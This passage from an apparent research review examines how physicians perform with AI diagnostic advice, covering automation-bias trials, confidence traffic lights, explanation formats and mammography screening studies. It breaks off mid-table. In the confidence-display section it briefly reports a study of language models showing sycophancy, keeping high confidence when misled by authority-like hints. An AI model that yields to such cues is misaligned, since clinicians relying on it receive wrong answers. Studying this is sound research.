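Qazi and colleagues then tested what trained physicians do when the advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians each diagnosed six cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. The errors were meant to be subtle but detectable by a trained doctor, according to the trial's registry entry, as reproduced by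 Veeva. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the model.

Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received some erroneous advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their rates of choosing the right diagnosis were 90.5% and 76.1%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same group later tested a warning display intended to reduce such losses.

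Qazi and colleagues call the loss automation bias. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that it is the ordinary effect of wrong information and not a special bias. The trial cannot rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The experiment that Sánchez describes favours the reply, because wrong advice did similar damage whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Warnings about AI might help if physicians trust machines too readily, but if plausible errors from any source mislead them, they need time and independent information to check the advice.

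The trial also does not establish over-reliance in the strict sense, because it did not measure how physicians perform without advice. In the research group's other trial, physicians without AI averaged only 42.6%, while physicians in this trial whose advice was wrong in half the cases scored 73.3%. The two scores are not directly comparable because the cases may have differed. But advice that is often wrong could still be better than none, even if it seriously harms particular patients.

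### The search for a team that beats both

The four trials that report scores for physicians without AI, physicians with AI, and the AI alone give these results:

| Trial | Model | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with standing instructions | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
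| Qazi and colleagues, trained physicians | GPT-4o | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |

*The first row gives medians and the others give means.*

The assisted physicians did not score higher than the AI alone in any of the trials. In the second and third rows, the gap is small enough that assisted physicians could still have a slight advantage.

Cardiology looks more promising because cardiologists and AI make different kinds of errors there. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise*, gave test reports from 204 patients, many with inherited heart disease, to three general cardiologists and to AMIE, an experimental medical AI system from Google. Specialists in inherited heart disease then judged the assessments without knowing who had written them. Of the clinically significant errors that the specialists described in the cardiologists'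 assessments, 92% were omissions, such as missing a diagnosis or failing to recommend family screening. About 65% of those in AMIE's assessments were suggestions of care that the patient might not need, mostly extra scans and heart monitoring.

Errors like these should be fairly easy to correct. A cardiologist who reads AMIE's assessment can add a test they forgot and ignore a scan the patient does not need. When the cardiologists revised their assessments after seeing AMIE's, the specialists preferred the revised version in 63.7% of cases and the original in 3.4%. But this comparison was not randomised, and the cardiologists were also seeing each case for a second time, after a two-month break. The specialists did not compare the revised assessments with AMIE's own.

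O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial, reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, using records from 107 real patients and a version of AMIE built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, and one of the two, chosen at random, could chat with AMIE and read its assessment. Both cardiologists could look at the original scans and heart tracings, while AMIE had only the written reports.

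Clinically significant errors appeared in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones, and important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4% respectively. The assisted cardiologists did not include significantly more unnecessary content, which suggests that they used AMIE's reminders without copying its unnecessary content. They reported clinically significant hallucinations (information AMIE had made up) in 6.5% of cases. AMIE often corrected itself when they challenged it.

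The specialists preferred the assisted assessment for 50 patients and the unassisted one for 35, and rated the other 22 as ties. O'Sullivan and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.02), but the evidence is weaker than that P value implies. If the specialists had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13% of the time, excluding ties. The evidence that assistance reduced errors and missing content is stronger.

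The trial had no AI-only arm, so it shows augmentation but cannot show complementarity. Complementarity seems more likely in this trial than in the others, because the cardiologists had information that AMIE lacked and seem to have been able to recognise many of its mistakes.

### Newer models

All of these trials used models that are now well behind the best. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers from Harvard and elsewhere compared a newer model with hundreds of clinicians on a range of clinical reasoning tasks. The model was from OpenAI's o1 series, according to the medical journal JMIR. OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning* reports that the model outperformed the physicians on many of the tasks, including emergency-room triage decisions based on messy records of real patients.

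The o1 series is also old by the standards of late 2026. In the comparison by Nkansah and colleagues described earlier, all five AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, beat the physicians by at least 10 points. None of those physicians had AI help, so the study does not show what they could have added to the newer models.

Better models should improve the performance of assisted physicians, but they also make the AI alone harder to beat. On the six cases that Goh and Everett and their colleagues used, GPT-4 scored about 90%, so even a perfect team could have beaten it by only about 10 percentage points. To detect complementarity with a current model, a trial needs harder cases, or cases in which the physician has information that the model lacks.

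### Why written cases favour the model

A written case, or vignette, leaves out much of a physician's work. Someone has already interviewed and examined the patient, ordered the first tests and decided which results to include. Goh and colleagues note that their trial therefore did not test how well physicians or GPT-4 do these tasks. GPT-4's score of 92% when used alone still depended on the clinicians who had gathered and summarised the facts.

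Vignettes also give the physician and the model the same information. In a clinic, a physician may notice that a patient looks frightened, struggles to stand or hesitates over a question about alcohol. None of this reaches the model unless someone types it in. According to the theory described earlier, vignettes reduce what the physician can add because both parties work from the same evidence.

In the cardiology trial, two tests gave different figures for the share of blood that a patient's heart pumped out with each beat, and AMIE concluded that one set of results must be wrong. Both were right, and they differed because the patient had received treatment between the tests. AMIE did not have the dates, but a cardiologist worked this out from the patient's chart.

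Everett and colleagues add that the text used to train language models often includes structured vignettes, so the format may suit the models. The marking can also help them, because the diagnostic trials gave most of their points for a complete list of findings for and against three diagnoses. A model produces such a list in seconds, while a physician with an hour for six cases may know the diagnosis and not bother to write down every finding that supports it.

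The format probably does not explain all of the models' lead. In the study by Nkansah and colleagues, the AI systems had to question invented patients themselves and still did better than the physicians. The emergency-room records in the *Science* study were less tidy than vignettes, though hospital staff had presumably decided what to write down. Trials are also beginning to test AI help during conversations with patients. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI system made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient and forming their first ideas. Advice at that stage can change which questions a physician asks, and therefore what information the physician and the AI have to work with.

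## Experiments that vary confidence displays and explanations

An AI system can give an answer alone or add a confidence score, a marked-up image, similar cases or a written argument. Developers hope these additions will help clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones, reducing both over-reliance and under-reliance. Researchers test this by giving comparable groups of readers the same cases and varying what appears next to the AI's answer.

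### Which errors a confidence score can catch

Suppose the AI in the 1,000-case example, which is wrong on 130 cases, labels 200 of its answers "low confidence". The clinician accepts the other 800 answers and decides the 200 labelled cases alone. The result depends on which answers get the label:

| Answers with the label | AI right on these 200 | Clinician right on these 200 | Team right on all 1,000 |
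|---|---|---|---|
| 200 chosen at random | 174 | 160 | 856 |
| 100 of the AI's errors and 100 of its right answers | 100 | 138 | 908 |

A random label just replaces the AI with a less accurate clinician on a fifth of the cases, so the team does worse than the AI alone, which gets 870 right. The informative label has an AUROC of about 0.83 for separating right answers from wrong ones, and it lifts the team to 90.8%. (The second row assumes that the label doesn't pick out cases that are especially hard for the clinician. In practice it probably would, and the gain would be smaller.)

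Even with the informative label, the AI makes 30 errors with high confidence. The clinician would have got about 16 of those cases right without the AI, but accepts the AI's wrong answers because nothing marks them as doubtful. A confidence display can't help with these errors and may make them harder to catch, since a high score is a reason not to look closely.

Language models make many errors with high confidence. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, three models explained radiology findings to patients and rated their own confidence out of 10. Of the errors that mattered most for safety, 61.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, 93.8% of GPT-4o mini's and 100% of Grok's had ratings of 8 or more. The ratings could still be informative if the models rated their right answers even higher. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* compared right and wrong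 answers directly and found that the models' average confidence did not differ significantly between them when the questions included a misleading hint that seemed to come from an authority.

### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

If a model rates its own answers inaccurately, other models might rate them more accurately. Qazi and colleagues tried this in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians trained to use language models each diagnosed six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

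One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, the average confidence of three models in it, shown as a number and a traffic light. The trial's registry entry lists the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 was rating its own advice. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it reached 100%, and orange in between.

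The physicians with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That figure covers all six cases, so it does not show the gain on the three with errors. If the whole gain came from those three, it would be about 15 points on each, roughly half the 28-point drop that erroneous advice seemed to cause in the group's first trial. But part of the gain may have come from the sound recommendations, which physicians might have followed more readily when the light was favourable. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

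Planted errors may have been easier for the traffic light to catch. When a researcher inserts a flaw into a recommendation, a second model has a good chance of detecting it, because that model probably would not have made the same mistake. Several models are more likely to share mistakes that arise naturally. If three models rated the kind of answer that most systems got wrong in *ClinEdge*, they might well agree that it was right. A trial with ChatGPT's own errors would be a much harder and more useful test of the traffic light.

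### Model confidence, good arguments and expert readers

A study of chest imaging by Song and colleagues, which *Radiology* published in August 2026, looked at confidence, the quality of the model's argument and the reader's expertise together. Ten readers diagnosed 100 cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. They first worked alone, as RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* describes, and then had help from one of two models, assigned at random. One was GPT-5 with a radiologist's written description of the images, which was right in 76% of cases. The other was GPT-4o with the images themselves, which was right in 27%. (The gap is partly a difference between models, so it does not measure how much the radiologists' descriptions helped.)

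AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio above 1 means that an outcome is more likely, and one below 1 that it is less likely:

| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio | What it would do to a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher model confidence | Reader uses the suggestion well | 3.82 | 79% |
| Greater reader expertise | Reader uses the suggestion well | 2.06 | 67% |
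| Better argument | Reader rejects a right suggestion | 0.79 | 44% |
| Better argument | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 1.71 | 63% |
| Greater reader expertise | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.54 | 35% |
| Greater reader confidence | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.80 | 44% |

The large figure for model confidence does not establish that readers used confidence to judge suggestions, because Song and colleagues did not assign it at random. If the models were right more often when they were confident, readers who accepted almost every suggestion would have done better on the confident ones even if they ignored confidence. The association was also weaker among expert readers.

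More troublingly, a better argument made readers more likely to accept a suggestion whether it was right or wrong. For one patient, whose chest wall mass was a solitary fibrous tumour, the model wrongly suggested a synovial sarcoma. Its argument scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. For another patient, the model correctly identified a rare fungal infection with an argument that scored 5 out of 5. Three of the five readers had been wrong when working alone, but all five gave the right diagnosis after seeing the model's suggestion.

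### Explanations that help readers check, and explanations that persuade

An explanation might give a reader something to check, such as the place on a scan where a fracture should be visible, or it might just make the answer more convincing. In an experiment, an explanation that helps readers check should make them accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, while one that only persuades should make them accept more of both.

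Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations did not make the team more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and confidence score. The participants were lay people doing everyday tasks. Clinicians know more about their subject, so they might be better at using an explanation to catch an error.

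A format may therefore help when it lets readers check the answer and do harm when it only makes the answer more persuasive. We can test this hypothesis on the medical experiments.

### Marked regions and comparison images

The most common explanation of an AI's answer about a medical image is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the answer. If a model relies on a chest drain to diagnose a collapsed lung, the heatmap should highlight the drain, and a radiologist should know to distrust the answer.

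In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing patients' acute respiratory failure. The clinicians assessed some patients without AI, some with predictions from an ordinary model and some with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not.

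Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points when it gave no explanation and by 9.1 points when it did, a difference that could be due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could have used them to catch the error but mostly did not. They would have had to notice that the colours lay over bone, realise that bone density does not indicate pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. A clinician who sees a patch of colour near the lungs may not notice that it lies over bone.

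Heatmaps also seem to add little when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose significantly, from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further increase.

In a 2024 experiment led by Drew Prinster at Johns Hopkins University, 220 physicians, most of them still in training, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right on six and wrong on two. Some physicians saw a local explanation, with boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a global explanation, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's own.

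When the AI's advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of readings with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. Boxes seemed to help most with findings that are easy to overlook but easy to confirm. When the AI correctly reported a rib fracture, 64% of physicians with a box got it right, compared with 46% with a comparison image. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, too small a difference to show that either format was better.

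These results suggest that the physicians used the boxes to check the AI's advice. However, they also agreed with the AI faster when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. We'd expect faster agreement with right advice if boxes make it easy to verify, but faster agreement with wrong advice suggests that some physicians took the box itself as evidence. The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either format is better than no explanation.

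Prinster's team also varied the AI's stated confidence, setting it at random between 65% and 94%, so it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Among physicians who received right advice, radiologists did better with boxes than with comparison images only when the stated confidence was low, and the other physicians did so only when it was high. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence swayed the other physicians, while radiologists distrusted comparison images shown with low confidence. The team also drew tighter boxes and chose more typical comparison images when confidence was high, so the number alone may not explain these results.

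An earlier experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues found that correct advice with marks on the X-ray improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that radiologists became more confident, but their accuracy improved only slightly and not significantly. The format of advice can therefore increase specialists' confidence without making them much more accurate.

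### Written explanations

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) compared four formats for AI advice in one experiment. In the first part, 623 members of the public each judged whether the skin marks in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless moles. An image-recognition model gave advice that was right on 10 photographs and wrong on two. Participants saw either only the prediction and its confidence, or the prediction with a heatmap, with similar cases, or with a written explanation.

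The AI raised the participants' average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, which is augmentation but falls short of the AI's own 83.3%. The table shows how each format changed this effect, in percentage points, compared with the bare prediction:

| Added to the prediction | Advice right | Advice wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | +0.9 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Similar cases | +2.3 | −2.4 | +1.5 |
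| Written explanation | +4.8 | −6.5 | +2.9 |

The middle column contains no positive numbers, so none of these formats helped people check the AI. The formats that helped more when the AI's advice was right also did more harm when it was wrong, which is what persuasion would produce. The extra harm from written explanations was statistically significant.

Written explanations still gave the best overall results because the AI was usually right. If people reacted to them in the same way, the same calculation implies that they would beat the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A purely persuasive format can therefore raise average accuracy, so a higher average in other experiments doesn't show that readers have become better at spotting errors.

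The way Xu and colleagues produced the explanations helps explain the pattern. An image-recognition model chose the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, then wrote reasons for it. A model given that task will write reasons for a wrong diagnosis as readily as for a right one. When the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, the explanation said that one half of the mole did not match the other. The description was fair, and asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but a lay reader had no way to know that it was not decisive. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

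In the second part, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that their accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. This is weaker evidence that they resisted the advice than it appears, because their first choice without AI was right in only 11.5% of cases, which left few correct answers for wrong advice to change. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative, since the students deferred more to wrong advice.

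Adding written explanations to the prediction did not make the physicians more accurate. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports an improvement of 17.7 points with the text and 25.8 points without it, a difference that was not significant. But the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when they had the text. If that result replicates, explanations could help physicians decide when to ask for a second opinion.

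Both lay people and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its advice before forming their own opinion, and among physicians the effect was particularly strong with written explanations. Both groups also did worse on wrong advice when they saw it first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, by contrast, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored at least as well as those who saw it second. The two results are compatible, because deferring to an AI that is usually right raises the average score but lowers scores on the cases it gets wrong.

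Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, looked more closely at the content of the explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were mostly not specialists. Each assessed 80 X-rays, 20 with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with an added heatmap, 20 with an added text explanation and 20 with both. The AI's suggestion was right for 70% of the X-rays. Three radiologists had scored how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right.

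The four formats made no significant difference on average across all cases. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants shown only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those shown a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those shown both. The most dangerous combination was a wrong suggestion with a mostly correct text, which can accurately describe what is visible in an image but still support the wrong diagnosis. This combination made participants about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than they were with no explanation.

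Text and a heatmap together worked best when correct advice came with an accurate explanation and wrong advice came with a poor one. In those cases, participants did 7.1 points better with both than with text alone. Kayser and colleagues think participants combined the visual and written clues to judge whether the AI was right. This is plausible, since text describing fluid at the base of the left lung looks doubtful if the heatmap is bright somewhere else, even if neither would raise suspicion alone.

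The participants did not realise which format helped them most. They liked text most and heatmaps least, and they judged the AI with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both used the same model. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, text and marked regions also increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses. Developers who choose a format based on clinicians' preferences may therefore choose the most persuasive one.

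### Lists of diagnoses and step-by-step reasoning

Two explanation formats come from how doctors work, and both seem to give them plenty to check. A differential diagnosis lists the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, and doctors learn to make one so that they don't settle on a single idea too early. Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, shows how the findings lead to one diagnosis.

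*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

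| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

*For the list, GPT-4's advice means the diagnosis it ranked first. Ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.*

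Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain and the only statistically significant one. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with radiologists who saw the list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with little explanation.

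Some of the gain came from GPT-4 itself, which got 16 of the 20 cases right when it had to reason step by step and 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. That one extra case could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point gap between the two groups of radiologists.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways, with conflicting results. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 had been equally right or equally wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with a single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. Help of any kind may have made little difference on these cases. With only 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, chance differences in skill could also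 matter. After the researchers adjusted for experience and similar factors, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the other two formats was no longer statistically significant.

It is therefore uncertain whether step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists judge the advice better. A hospital using GPT-4 would still have had good reason to ask for the reasoning, since it came with better advice.

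When GPT-4 gave a list of five diagnoses and the first was wrong, radiologists chose it in 63–80% of cases, more than twice as often as they followed a wrong single diagnosis. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4 ranked the wrong disease first, the right one was second, and many radiologists still passed over it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so readers stop looking for diseases not on the list. This would explain why radiologists missed a diagnosis that GPT-4 had left out, but not why they passed over one it had ranked second. Perhaps seeing four weaker candidates made the first look stronger. The comparison between lists and single diagnoses is not quite fair, because GPT-4 made errors on different cases in each format, and its wrong first choices in the lists may have been more plausible.

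Ranked lists were more useful in the study by Zöller and colleagues than in the new experiment. Their formula gave fixed credit to second and third places, whereas the radiologists seem to have given those places very little.

### Problems for the checking hypothesis

The hypothesis fits the results for lay people well. They could not test a claim about the symmetry of a mole, and the more information an explanation gave them, the more they followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The hypothesis is also consistent with the study by Song and colleagues, in which expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because they could compare the argument with what they knew. Whether a format allows checking therefore depends partly on the reader. A medical student may find a paragraph persuasive without being able to test it as a chest radiologist can.

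Two results do not fit well with the hypothesis that explanations help when they let readers check the AI's answer. The heatmaps in Jabbour's trial allowed clinicians to check the model, but most did not benefit. Lists of diagnoses appear to invite comparison more than any other format, but they did worst in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. If these results are dismissed because neither format really let readers check the answer, the hypothesis could fit any result. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure beforehand how well readers can detect errors from each kind of explanation, then see whether that predicts which format works best.

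The experiments also produced conflicting results on written explanations. Text increased over-reliance among the lay people studied by Xu and colleagues and the non-specialists studied by Kayser and colleagues, while the radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues did best with a long written argument. Both the readers' expertise and the texts differed across these experiments. In the first two, a model chose an answer first and the text was based on it. In the third, GPT-4 produced its reasoning and diagnosis together, which changed the diagnosis as well as the explanation. Resolving the conflict would require giving specialists and non-specialists the same diagnoses with and without the same step-by-step reasoning, which no experiment has yet done.

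Radiologists' ratings of the explanations in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues suggest a more precise version of the hypothesis. Explanations helped when they were good for right answers and poor for wrong ones, and misled when the reverse was true. Readers must be able to see a difference between explanations of right answers and those of wrong ones, just as a confidence score must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This also explains the heatmap results in Jabbour's trial, where the heatmaps did differ when the model was wrong, but not in a way that clinicians recognised.

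If this is right, better models could make explanations less useful as a warning. When a weak model is wrong, its argument is often clumsy enough to reveal the error. A strong model makes fewer errors but can produce good arguments for them, and Song and colleagues found that readers accept more wrong suggestions when the argument is good. The explanations most likely to remain useful would make claims that a reader can check without trusting the model, such as the location of a fracture or the date of a laboratory result.

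Practice may also affect how people use explanations. Readers who never find out which answers were right cannot learn which explanations to distrust, and pooled analyses have compared the effect of explanations with and without this feedback. Researchers have tested a wider range of displays outside medicine, where it is easier to recruit enough participants to compare many designs at once. These tests include ten formats shown to people checking facts.

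## Results from screening programmes and clinics that use AI

In routine breast screening, fewer than 1 in 100 women have cancer, and a reader's mistakes harm real patients. Software that raises readers' scores in an experiment may add nothing under these conditions. Software used in American clinics long before today's AI systems had raised scores in experiments but did not help in practice.

### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

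Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. Early support for CAD came largely from reader studies. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer had been missed at screening. They identified these cancers in 42% of readings with CAD and 32% without it. They also recalled healthy women in 24% of readings with CAD, up from 17% without it. CAD had marked 82% of the healthy women's mammograms.

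The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began covering it in 2001, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that radiologists were using it on 74% of American mammograms by 2008.

Later large studies of ordinary practice had discouraging results. Fenton, Taplin and Carney (2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which installed CAD during the study. At those seven, cancer detection rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Radiologists recalled 32% more women, and 20% more women had a biopsy, according to Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*. Across all 43 facilities, AUROC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

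In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues reported on 323,973 women and 271 radiologists, using digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. They found that computer-aided detection (CAD) did not improve sensitivity, specificity or the number of cancers detected. Some of the radiologists worked both with and without CAD, and their sensitivity was lower with it. This comparison removes differences in skill between radiologists who used CAD and those who didn't.

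The rarity of cancer probably explains much of the disappointment with CAD. If CAD marks 82% of healthy women's mammograms and about 4 women in 1,000 have cancer, a radiologist sees roughly 200 marked mammograms from healthy women for every woman with cancer, so a mark is weak evidence of cancer.

Both studies were observational, so facilities with CAD may have differed from the others in other ways. A randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, had more favourable results. It concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers without it. This comparison matters in Europe, where screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram.

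### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023). The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists knew the score before they started. If it was 8 or higher, they first read the mammogram without the AI's marks and then switched them on. They also had instructions to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

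Lång and colleagues chose to show radiologists the score first because they expected them to raise fewer false alarms when they knew the risk was low, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high. But a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who isn't expecting it and may miss it. Experiments in which readers were shown wrong AI output give good reason to worry about this.

The final results come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*:

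| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, are the best check on what screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result shows that AI-supported reading is no worse by that standard, but not that it is better.

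Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Two random groups of this size should have about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably have been found at a later screening round, or never. Finding a dangerous cancer a round early could save a life, but finding one that would never have caused symptoms leads to needless treatment. Both kinds of finding raise sensitivity, which here means the share of all known cancers that screening found.

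The types of extra cancer found are fairly reassuring. Most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Of the 21 extra ductal carcinomas in situ (early cancers confined to the milk ducts), 12 were high-grade and none were low-grade. But as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

In MASAI, radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without, a difference that could be due to chance. This result fits poorly with hints from the archive studies that AI is good at finding these cancers.

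An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women shows what the AI and the radiologists each contributed. In the AI group, 2,875 women had a score of 10, and they accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found. Recalling all of these women would have produced more than 2,600 apparent false alarms. The radiologists recalled only 416 of the women, and did not recall 61% of those in the highest-risk 1%. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, the radiologists found six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 readings.

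A newer version of the software may rank cancers better without finding many more of the ones that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one on archived mammograms from Norway. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, which should make single reading of mammograms with lower scores safer. The share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. Some interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram, so no software could find them all.

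### PRAIM: an alert after the radiologist has decided

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on Germany's PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. For radiologists who chose to use it, the AI tagged the least suspicious mammograms, more than half of the total, as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided a "safety net", an alert that appeared if the radiologist judged the mammogram to be clear. The alert showed the area the AI had flagged and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

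At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 women. The AI flagged 3,959 of their mammograms as suspicious. The radiologist had already raised a concern about some of these, so the AI displayed an alert for only 2,233. Radiologists changed their assessment for 1,077 of these, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. This was one diagnosis for every 11 alerts displayed, and 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group.

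Radiologists also overruled the AI in the other direction, by referring women whose mammograms it had tagged as normal. The two kinds of correction had very different yields:

| | Radiologist accepted an alert | Radiologist referred a "normal" mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 1,077 | 8,032 |
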